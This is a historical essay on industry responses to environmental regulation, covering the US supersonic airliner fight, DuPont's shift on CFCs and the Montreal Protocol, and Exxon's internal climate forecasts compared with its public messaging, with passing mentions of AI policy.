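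The Department of Transportation, which had absorbed the FAA, estimated that without the aircraft the country would lose $72 billion in trade by 1990. The estimate left out what Americans would spend abroad if faster flights led them to travel more. A government panel that included this spending had concluded in 1969 that the aircraft would make the balance of payments worse. William Magruder, the programme's new director, argued in his speech *The SST and the Good Earth* (1970) that Americans would fly supersonic anyway, in Concordes if not in Boeings, and so would spend the money abroad whatever Congress decided. On that reasoning, the spending was not a cost of building the American aircraft. The argument holds if Concorde sells widely, but that was in dispute, and Magruder himself put the American aircraft 21 to 27 per cent ahead of Concorde on economics.

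Enke was one of the few people who tried to find out whether American restraint would change Europe's plans. In January 1966 he went to Paris and London to explore slowing both programmes together, and found British officials who expected losses but felt they could do little about them. Someone leaked his talks to the British press, the FAA responded with favourable reports on Concorde, and American officials did not take the idea further. Yet each side was reacting to the other. Kennedy launched his programme because of Concorde, and the CIA reported in 1966 that the French wanted to start production quickly, partly because they worried about the American aircraft.

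A study for Congress, also called *The Supersonic Transport*, suggested that the harm would be the same and that the decision might concern only "whose SST" the world's environment received (Chatham and Huddle, 1971). But a sonic boom affects only people near the flight path, so a country can protect its residents by banning supersonic flight over its land, whoever built the aircraft. Damage to the upper atmosphere would reach everyone, but its size depends on how many aircraft fly and how much fuel they burn. The American aircraft was roughly twice as heavy as Concorde, and its planners hoped to sell hundreds.

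### The Garwin Report

Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. Senior officials wrote one, and their panels reported that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable and that the threat from foreign competitors "was not materializing". Outside experts led by Richard Garwin, a physicist on the president's science advisory committee, wrote the other and recommended ending the contracts and withdrawing government support.

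Nixon approved the aircraft that September, and his administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Congressman Henry Reuss got the officials' review released within weeks, but the Garwin Report stayed secret throughout the debate. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had written privately in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later he supported it, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." In August 1970 Magruder assured the Senate that the government's scientific advisers had found no evidence that the aircraft was likely to do significant harm to the environment. That is very hard to reconcile with what the officials' own panel had written about booms.

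Garwin could still give his own opinion, and in 1970 he told Congress that the SST would make as much noise at the airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. Magruder called such comparisons "scientific mischief". Garwin was comparing sound energy, while Magruder was concerned with how annoying people would find the noise. The SST would produce 125 decibels of perceived noise, 17 more than the limit for a new ordinary jet. Each extra 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, so the SST would produce 10^1.7, or about 50, times as much as one jet. But people find a noise only about twice as annoying for each extra 10 decibels, so they would find the SST 2^1.7, or a little over three, times as annoying. Garwin had not said it would be 50 times as annoying, and technical witnesses at a Senate hearing agreed with his figure. Magruder's better argument was that the aircraft would climb so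 fast that people beyond the airport would hear less noise than they did from existing jets.

Gary Soucie of the campaign group Friends of the Earth sued to obtain the Garwin report. On 13 April 1971 an appeals court ruled that a lower court had wrongly exempted the president's science office from the Freedom of Information Act, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) explains. The government had released the report by August, several months after Congress voted to stop the aircraft.

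### Ozone and flying saucers

A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In May 1970 Russell Train, the head of Nixon's own environmental council, told a congressional committee that exhaust from 500 supersonic aircraft could, over some years, raise the water vapour at their cruising height by 50 to 100 per cent. The added water could destroy some of the ozone. Two months later Magruder put the rise at about 3 per cent for 400 aircraft, and pointed out that a single severe thunderstorm could carry as much water to that height as all of them would in a day.

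In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House subcommittee that ozone loss from a large fleet could cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Supporters of the aircraft ridiculed his suggestion, from his research on unidentified flying objects (UFOs), that UFOs might be connected with power cuts. The transcript, UFO Scans' *Hearings Before a Subcommittee of the Committee on Appropriations*, is in an online collection of UFO documents. His opinions on UFOs were a reason to check his figures, but they did not show that the figures were wrong. Scientists at a summer study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already expressed concern about the atmosphere in 1970.

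Senator Barry Goldwater had made a broader attack on alarmism that December, accusing prominent scientists of "scare techniques". Primack and von Hippel found that several of the far-fetched claims he mocked seem to have come from a section titled "Scenarios of Doom" in a Library of Congress report by George Chatham. Chatham, who co-wrote the study for Congress, also sat on both councils that advised Magruder on the environment.

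Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the thing to worry about in engine exhaust was nitric oxide, not water. A molecule of nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen, then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom, which makes more ordinary oxygen. Because the reaction does not use up the nitric oxide, a little of it can destroy a lot of ozone. (Chlorine from CFCs, the subject of a later dispute, works in a similar way.) Johnston calculated in *Science* that a large fleet could cut the ozone by about half, but his paper came out in August 1971, too late to influence the votes in March.

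### The votes of 1971

Support in Congress had been weakening for a year. The House approved funding for the airliner by only four votes in May 1970, and the Senate voted 52 to 41 against it in December. The two houses could not agree, so a stopgap law funded the project until 31 March 1971, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023).

On 18 March the House voted 215 to 204 to strike out $134 million in funding for prototypes, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15*. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. In May the House reversed its decision, and Nixon congratulated it on behalf of the thousands who worked on the aircraft. The Senate voted down the revived funding on 19 May, by 58 to 37.

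Historians disagree about what ended the project. Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the deciding factor. Primack and von Hippel think that noise drew the public's attention, but that members of Congress withdrew their support because they saw better uses for the money. These explanations are compatible, because the aircraft would sell fewer seats if booms kept it off routes over land.

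### What became of the rivals

Airlines had reserved 64 Concordes by October 1966. Pan American and TWA gave up their reservations in 1973, and only 14 Concordes entered service, seven each with the national airlines of Britain and France. They flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the model carried passengers for only about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978.

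Boeing did lay off many workers, but a downturn in civil aviation was also to blame, as the NASA history *The Space Shuttle Decision* notes. Magruder had warned that a European "cartel" might challenge American makers with a family of aircraft that included Concorde, and he mentioned a planned twin-engined airbus with 250 seats. He was right to take that aircraft seriously, though Airbus eventually matched Boeing with subsonic jets.

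After the vote the Department of Transportation paid for a large study of the atmosphere, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program. It reported around the start of 1975 that a fleet of several hundred large supersonic aircraft could reduce ozone by 10 per cent or more, but that the few Concordes and Tu-144s then planned would have too small an effect to detect. Several scientists complained that the summary stressed the second finding and so led newspapers to report the study as good news. In the late 1970s new measurements of reaction speeds led some modellers to predict that the aircraft would slightly increase ozone. After further corrections in the early 1980s, the models again predicted a loss, and by the 1990s the estimated loss, assuming cleaner engines, was around 1 per cent or less. Johnston had been right that nitrogen oxides mattered, but his estimate of the damage was far too high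 for the aircraft that engineers later proposed.

The feared loss of the airliner market to Concorde never came, mainly because Concorde made no money for its builders. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and oil prices rose steeply in 1973. If Concorde had been cheap to run, Halaby might have been right about the cost of staying out. American rules also made it harder to sell. By 1973 the FAA had banned civil aircraft from making sonic booms over American land, which closed the routes between New York and California to all supersonic airliners.

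## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1996: an industry that changed sides

By 1974 more than a dozen groups of scientists had calculated how much ozone supersonic aircraft might destroy. That June two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could also destroy ozone. These gases pushed deodorant out of spray cans and cooled refrigerators and air conditioners. They came from the same General Motors laboratories as leaded petrol. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In March 1988, after almost 14 years of dispute, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, before any law or treaty required it to stop entirely.

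### How a spray can could thin the ozone layer

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are not poisonous, do not burn and hardly react with anything. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Molina and Rowland worked out where they would go:

1. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.
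2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. Like the nitric oxide in aircraft exhaust, a chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so it can go on to attack more ozone.

Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, reported that each chlorine atom could destroy about a thousand ozone molecules before it formed a less reactive compound. Rowland predicted that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually remove 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone. Because CFCs rise slowly, the loss would keep growing for ten years or more after everyone stopped using them, and some of the effect could last a century. Waiting to see damage before acting would therefore lead to considerably more damage.

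Few people noticed their warning at first. Rowland and Molina recalled in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001) that they were describing an invisible gas that harmed an invisible layer and let in invisible rays. The press took an interest in September 1974, when they told a chemists' meeting that people should stop releasing CFCs. Rowland's wife threw out the family's 15 spray cans, and he remembered thinking that there were 6 billion to go.

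### "Prepared to stop production"

On 30 June 1975 DuPont ran an almost full-page advertisement in the New York Times. The company wrote that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. It added that no experiment had yet shown such depletion, and that no significant effect would occur during "the three years needed to develop definitive information". Ethyl and Philip Morris had made similar promises about leaded petrol and cigarettes.

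Elsewhere the company sounded less open to persuasion. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile study of its conduct, the chairman told a trade magazine that July that the theory was "a science fiction tale". EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes another DuPont advertisement from 1975: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." It also reports that an article in Aerosol Age implied that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

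Harold Schiff, a Canadian chemist quoted by Scepticwatch (2012), recalled the industry objecting that nobody had proved that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they split apart there, or that the chlorine this released was destroying ozone. Measurements in 1975 and 1976 answered all three objections. Nineteen manufacturers had paid for some of the research, through a programme that included looking in the stratosphere for chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. This programme could have confirmed the theory, whereas the cigarette makers' research committee had avoided any study that might settle its question. The companies could not control the findings anyway, because the federal government spent $14.2 million on the subject in a year when they were committing little more than $1 million.

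The industry also paid a critic, Richard Scorer, to tour the United States denouncing the research. Scorer was a British professor of theoretical mechanics who published an article called "The danger of environmental jitters" in New Scientist in June 1975, according to Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012). Reporters publicly discredited him, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, and the industry turned to blaming volcanoes instead.

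Forecasts of economic loss varied with how much of the economy they included. A DuPont spokesman said industries tied to CFCs contributed over $8 billion a year and employed more than 200,000 Americans. Rowland remembered an industry figure of $200 billion.

In an insider's account reproduced in The Parrot and the Igloo, a public relations man named Makovsky later explained that the campaign's real purpose was to give the companies time to find another propellant. This is *strategic framing*, which means choosing an argument for its effect on regulation, whether or not the speaker believes it. Some of the people asking for more research surely did want the answer, but their request helped the campaign whatever their motive.

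### The spray-can ban of 1978

In June 1975 a federal task force recommended restricting CFCs "unless new scientific evidence is found to remove the cause for concern", which put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. It made the recommendation subject to a study by the National Academy of Sciences, but the manufacturers' customers did not wait for the results. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that year that it would give up CFC sprays. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays.

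The Academy was about to report in April 1976 when Rowland and Molina said they might have been wrong to ignore chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine. They had assumed it would be too scarce in the stratosphere to matter. The Observer declared that the "Aerosol scare 'may be over'", according to the New Statesman (2012). The Academy needed about six months to redo its calculations, and then confirmed that CFCs would reduce ozone in a two-volume report that Rowland summed up as "yes" and "but".

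In March 1978 three federal agencies banned most CFC sprays, and EBSCO dates the final stage of the ban to April 1979. The federal rule came about four years after the 1974 warning, and Oregon's came only one year after it. The evidence in 1978 was no stronger than the evidence against cigarettes in 1954. But manufacturers could easily switch to hydrocarbon propellants, pumps or roll-on sticks, and deodorant users lost almost nothing. Nobody had a replacement as cheap for the CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and those uses kept growing.

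### Predictions that rose and then fell

Scientists kept revising how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on releasing CFCs at about the current rate.

| When | Who made the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Rowland | 7–13% |
| 1976 | National Academy | 7.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy | 16.5%, give or take 11.5 points |
| 1981 | European workshop, with newer reaction speeds | about 10% |
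| Early 1980s | National Academy | 2–4% |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a British government study considered such estimates of doubtful significance. That doubt reflected real uncertainty in the science. The Academy's later figure fell outside the margin of error it had given in 1979. Chemists were still measuring how fast the reactions went, and modellers had begun to add other gases that were also increasing, such as methane. By 1984 some models showed ozone rising in the lower atmosphere.

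But the predictions of ozone loss could also have been too low. In 1984 Rowland and a colleague found that two of the compounds thought to keep chlorine from destroying ozone reacted with each other within a second in laboratory equipment. If that also happened in the stratosphere, the predicted loss would rise from 4 to 32 per cent.

In October 1980, when the predicted ozone loss stood at 16.5 per cent, the EPA proposed freezing American production at its current level. The industry answered that the agency should wait until someone had measured a significant loss. Rabin (1981), in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, objected that by then the releases might already have passed the tolerable limit. A loss of 1 or 2 per cent was also hard to detect, because ozone at middle latitudes varies by about 25 per cent between seasons.

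Other countries' emissions were a harder problem for the EPA. A pound of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, and the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's emissions. The agency calculated that if American emissions fell by 70 per cent and other countries did nothing, the eventual ozone loss would fall only from 32 to 26 per cent. "Others will do it anyway" was therefore a good argument in the case of CFCs, though it had been a weak one for the supersonic airliner, whose sonic booms a country could keep off its own land.

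DuPont and other producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist the proposal. The Alliance was hardly needed, because the public thought the spray-can ban had dealt with the matter, the Reagan administration disliked new rules, and estimates of ozone loss were falling. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

### The hole, and the change of side

Joe Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1957. In the early 1980s their spring readings dropped so far that they suspected their instruments. They published in 1985, and NASA then went back to satellite readings that its software had set aside as suspiciously low and found that the ozone had thinned over an area larger than the United States. No model had predicted it, and in 1986 scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or the weather was responsible.

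That June a spokesman for the manufacturers told a Senate hearing that nothing justified further regulation. That month two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of the science. They found that growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont's senior managers accepted their advice to hold production at its existing level. In September the Alliance endorsed limits, and DuPont then issued a statement supporting a worldwide cap under a United Nations treaty.

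In that statement, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, and cited 20 years of measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone. In 1975 it had expected definitive answers within three years and had asked governments to wait for them. Because it now thought the answers could take decades, it concluded that it would be "prudent" to limit emissions in the meantime.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, though the company still said the science justified a limit and not an immediate reduction. That month an American research aircraft flying over Antarctica found large amounts of chlorine monoxide where two-thirds of the ozone had disappeared in just over three weeks, and after that few scientists doubted that CFCs were the cause.

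Early in 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Then, on 15 March, the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Statisticians had looked for such a loss for 11 years and missed it because they assumed it would be the same all year. Neil Harris, one of Rowland's students, found it by comparing winters with other winters. So much of the loss was already in the records that DuPont found reassuring in 1986.

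McFarland had been the only industry member of the panel. He and Steed recommended ending almost all production, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. An agreement signed in London in 1990 extended the phase-out worldwide.

In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the deadline for ending CFC production forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to go faster. The industrial countries ended almost all production by the end of 1995, six months before the date DuPont had warned against. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Some politicians were slower than the industry to accept the ban. In September 1995, AIP reported, a House subcommittee was still hearing witnesses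 for and against it.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont says it followed the science. Richard Heckert, the chairman who had refused the senators, said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". The timing of the company's March 1988 decision to phase out CFCs supports him. But his account doesn't explain why DuPont supported a cap in September 1986, when it said the uncertainties were still large. Steed and McFarland's finding about growth was, however, a scientific reason for one.

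Maxwell and Briscoe stress DuPont's financial motives. The company had had too much factory capacity since the spray-can ban, and CFC prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

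This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. DuPont already had poor profits and a list of possible substitutes in 1980, when it was fighting the EPA's proposal, so neither can explain by itself why it changed sides in 1986. It also did not behave like a company with a secret plan, since it had let the research on substitutes lapse.

Fear of American-only rules better explains when the industry changed sides. American producers had lost an estimated fifth of the world market because of the spray-can ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. After the ozone hole made headlines, Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. A treaty would bind foreign rivals too, and DuPont's support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

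Liability may have mattered, but the evidence is thin. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not mention it, and a patient with skin cancer could hardly have shown whose CFCs had caused the disease. Still, DuPont would have looked bad in court if it had kept making CFCs after publicly promising to stop and after its own scientist had endorsed the panel's work.

The threat of American regulation probably led DuPont to change its position in 1986. Substitutes made the change affordable, and the 1988 findings led to a phase-out instead of a cap.

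### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle gave a general explanation of why firms sometimes want to be regulated. In 1976 he had joined a federal office that reviewed proposed rules, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in abolishing them.

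His example was laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for them because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Politicians can repeat the Baptists' moral argument in public, while the bootleggers quietly help with money. On this account, firms want protection from competitors, new technology and losses, and a rule with a good cause behind it can provide all three.

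In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the two groups want different details. Bootleggers would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because it would hurt their sales. He cited the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land to protect the spotted owl. Protection of the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Timber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter profit was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier.

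The details of DuPont's conduct fit the pattern best. The company wanted to replace many CFCs with related gases called HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though much less. When environmental groups sought to ban many of those as well, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990 and taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, so the company got less than it had hoped. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, similarly sought the EPA's help in promoting its newest coolants and holding off greener rivals.

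Yandle wrote that bootleggers and Baptists are "everywhere", but this is also a weakness of his theory, because almost any rule will profit somebody. A firm's profit from a rule is also weak evidence of whether the rule is good. *Regulatory capture* means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public, but the Montreal Protocol served both. A more useful test, including for the AI developers who now ask for regulation, is whether a firm will accept a version of the rule that removes its advantage. DuPont failed this test over HCFCs in 1990, but by 1991 it had partly passed by accepting limits on the most damaging ones.

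### Did DuPont keep its promise?

DuPont's 1975 promise was easier to check than Ethyl's or Philip Morris's. DuPont named the product, the harm and what it would do, and gave a period of three years. Most importantly, it did not control the evidence, because the government funded most of the research and the National Academy judged the results. But it was vague about how much evidence would count as "reputable" and who would decide.

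DuPont broke its promise if the Academy's findings were sufficient evidence. The Academy confirmed the theory in 1976 and doubled its estimate of the ozone loss in 1979, and the company went on selling CFCs and fighting the EPA. But if the promise depended on a measured loss, DuPont kept it within nine days of the Trends Panel's report.

The advertisement supports the stricter judgement. In it, DuPont said that three years would bring definitive information and that no significant effect on ozone would occur in that time. It could therefore hardly have meant a measured loss of ozone, and must have meant confirmation of the chemistry, which scientists had largely achieved by 1978. When DuPont asked for a measured loss after that, it raised the standard it had set for itself.

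The ten years between 1978 and 1988 mattered because world production of CFCs, which had dipped after the spray-can ban, was back to its mid-1970s level by 1986. In 2000 Molina expected the ozone hole over Antarctica to last until about the middle of the 21st century.

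## Climate change: what oil companies knew and what they said

Oil companies could not switch products as easily as the makers of CFCs, who had others to sell, because burning oil itself releases carbon dioxide. The gas lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat the Earth gives off, so adding more of it warms the surface. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives at a symposium in New York that burning fossil fuels would do this. In 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

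Exxon at first behaved very differently from the cigarette makers. In the late 1970s it began its own climate research, fitted a supertanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide, and let its scientists publish in journals.

### Exxon's forecasts

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's top managers on the greenhouse effect. By 1982 Exxon had its own graph of how carbon dioxide and temperature would rise over the next century, which it sent to many managers in a briefing marked proprietary.

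In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 journal papers and found 16 usable projections, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside work.

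Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures from the year of the document up to 2019, in two ways. The first was warming per decade. The second divided the warming by the forcing, which is the extra heat that the added gas traps, because a forecaster can get the physics right and still mispredict the warming if people burn more or less fuel than expected. For carbon dioxide, the forcing in watts per square metre is 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration), so doubling the concentration gives about 3.7.

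On the 1982 graph, for example, the world is 1.3°C warmer at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. The forcing between those levels is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or 1.54 watts per square metre. A full doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7, so the graph implies warming of 1.3 × 3.7 ÷ 1.54, or about 3.1°C, per doubling, which is close to the middle of the Academy's range.

They also gave each projection a *skill score*, which compares its error with that of predicting no change. If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade and the forecast was 0.25°C, the forecast missed by 0.05 and "no change" missed by 0.20, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75 per cent. A forecast of 0.40°C would also miss by 0.20 and so score zero.

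| | 16 projections in Exxon's documents | 18 projections by academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming forecast per decade | 0.20°C, give or take 0.04 | 0.19°C, give or take 0.03 |
| Average skill on warming over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill allowing for emissions | 67% | 69% |

The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66 per cent on warming over time, depending on the scenario. Ten of Exxon's 16 projections matched the measured warming within the margin of error, and 12 did once Supran and colleagues allowed for emissions. Of the six that missed before that adjustment, two forecast too much warming and four too little.

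The sample is effectively smaller than 16, because some projections were high and low scenarios from the same model. The matching test also favors vague forecasts, since observations are more likely to fall within wide error bars. The skill scores don't have that weakness, and they give similar results. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against the company, which is a reason to check their work, but the documents are public and others can repeat the calculations.

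Nobody could have known in 1982 that Exxon's forecasts would turn out well, so their accuracy is poor evidence of what its managers believed at the time. The confidence of Exxon's scientists is better evidence. Their projections carried an uncertainty of about 21 per cent, against 16 per cent for independent academics, and none of theirs allowed for zero warming. Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 estimated when it would be possible to tell human-caused warming from natural ups and downs, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The United Nations' climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

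### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo set out a public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The position also included resisting "sensationalizing" that could lead to uneconomic alternatives to fossil fuels, according to an essay by Cassidy for Georgetown University. Later public statements differ from the research on several questions.

| Question | The company's scientists | The company in public |
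|---|---|---|
| Might an ice age be coming instead? | Black's 1977 briefing showed a "super-interglacial", hotter than any time in at least 150,000 years | Chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1997 that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| When would human-caused warming be detectable? | Around 2000 | In 2004 the company said that uncertainties still limited any objective measure of the human role |
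| How much would 600 parts per million differ from 450? | 1.3°C, on the 1982 graph | Chief executive Rex Tillerson said in 2015 that "the models simply are not that good" |
| How much more carbon could people burn and stay below 2°C? | 251 to 716 billion tonnes between 2015 and 2100; recent estimates are 442 to 651 billion | Supran and colleagues know of no warning to investors or the public |

Raymond's attack on alarmism had some truth in it, since about 14 per cent of the relevant papers published from 1965 to 1977 had expected cooling. But he left out that his own company's scientists had agreed with the majority.

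After journalists published ExxonMobil's internal papers in 2015, the company called the accusations "deliberately cherry-picked" and told people to "Read the documents", according to Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, sorting 187 documents by whether each accepted that climate change is real and human-caused. About 80 per cent of the internal papers and 83 per cent of the journal articles accepted this. Among the company's paid, editorial-style advertisements in the New York Times, 12 per cent accepted it and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

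In 2020, Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil research executive, objected in the same journal that most of the advertisements came from Mobil while the internal science came from Exxon, and that the two were separate companies until 1999. This matters to any charge of manufactured doubt, because Mobil's copywriters may never have seen Exxon's memos. Supran and Oreskes (2020) stood by their conclusion in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. The merged company also ran advertisements that promoted doubt, and Swarup's objection does not apply to the statements of Raymond and Tillerson, who ran the company that held the research.

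ExxonMobil also has a fair point that it published much of its science, whereas R.J. Reynolds kept its research on tobacco compounds out of print. But ExxonMobil's work appeared in specialist journals, and far more people saw the advertisements. DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021) quotes Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist whom undercover activists recorded that year. Asked about the past, he said, "Did we aggressively fight against some of the science? Yes". The company disowned his comments.

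Exxon's scientists were capable, and governments could have learned a good deal from them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy industry as one comparison for AI, and recommends drawing on companies' expertise while checking their safety claims independently.

### The petroleum institute in 1980

Oil companies also discussed the subject together. By the late 1970s the American Petroleum Institute, their main trade association, had a task force on carbon dioxide and climate. In February 1980 it invited John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University, to brief its members.

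Laurmann told them that the warming would be "barely noticeable" by 2005 but would have "globally catastrophic effects" by the 2060s. According to DeSmog, he also warned that warming of 2.5°C, which he expected between those dates, could "bring world economic growth to a halt". He expected these effects too early because he assumed that emissions would grow by about 3 per cent a year, and they have grown roughly half as fast. But he also argued that new energy sources take decades to replace old ones, so waiting for visible damage would leave too little time.

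Six months later the institute published *Two Energy Futures*, a booklet calling for more coal, oil and gas. It acknowledged that carbon dioxide was a "pollutant" but cast doubt on the gas's role in global warming. The historian Benjamin Franta, who found the booklet in an archive, told DeSmog (2021) that it misrepresented what prominent scientists had said, and that the industry was therefore not acting in good faith even then. Other writers had dated organised disinformation on climate to 1989.

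The booklet is weaker evidence than Franta suggests. One engineer's briefing doesn't commit a trade association to his view, and in 1980 scientists still disagreed about how soon the warming would matter. Still, the public got a reassuring booklet after the institute's members had asked an expert and received a frightening answer.

### "Theory (not fact)"

In 1991 the coal and electricity industries, rather than the oil companies, planned a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Their group, the Information Council on the Environment, tested radio and newspaper advertisements in three small cities, including Fargo, North Dakota. One read "Who told you the earth was warming... Chicken Little?" In another, the group asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the Earth was getting warmer. The planners aimed the campaign partly at older, less educated men who did not usually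 look for information. Someone leaked the plans to the press, and the campaign soon ended.

The Chicken Little line was a straw man, because no climate scientist had claimed that the sky was about to fall. Goldberg and Vandenberg found straw-man arguments in only one of the five groups they studied, the Marshall Institute's climate sceptics and their associates.

Industry groups set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. Its members came from oil, coal, car making and manufacturing, and Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute were among its leaders. In public, the coalition accepted that a natural greenhouse effect existed but questioned the human contribution to warming. Michael Baroody told a House subcommittee on its behalf that there was "still substantial uncertainty about the importance of human-induced global warming".

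In 1995 the coalition's technical advisers drafted a primer for members. They wrote that the potential effect of human emissions on climate was "well established and cannot be denied". They also found the theories of leading sceptics unconvincing, including the idea that changes in the sun explained the warming. The coalition left their assessment of these theories out of the version it circulated. The draft surfaced in a lawsuit, and the New York Times reported on it in 2009. Few documents in the climate record come closer to showing manufactured doubt, because the coalition was promoting uncertainty while its own advisers knew the sceptics' arguments were weak.

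### Kyoto: "It's not global and it won't work"

In December 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which industrial countries would cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by around 2010. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The coalition and its allies spent about $13 million that autumn on American advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

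This was race framing again, but the case was stronger than for the supersonic airliner. Carbon dioxide, like CFCs, does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and factories could move to countries without limits. China then emitted much less than America, but now emits more than twice as much. Critics were right that a treaty without China could not stabilise the climate.

The treaty's opponents were less convincing when they argued that the United States should wait for China to accept limits. The Montreal Protocol had also let rich countries act first, giving developing countries ten extra years to give up CFCs, and DuPont had supported it. In October 1997 Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, warned developing countries in a speech in Beijing that restrictions on fossil fuels would hold back their growth. The campaign was telling Americans to wait for China while one of its backers was advising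 China not to act, so it was not trying very hard to make the treaty global.

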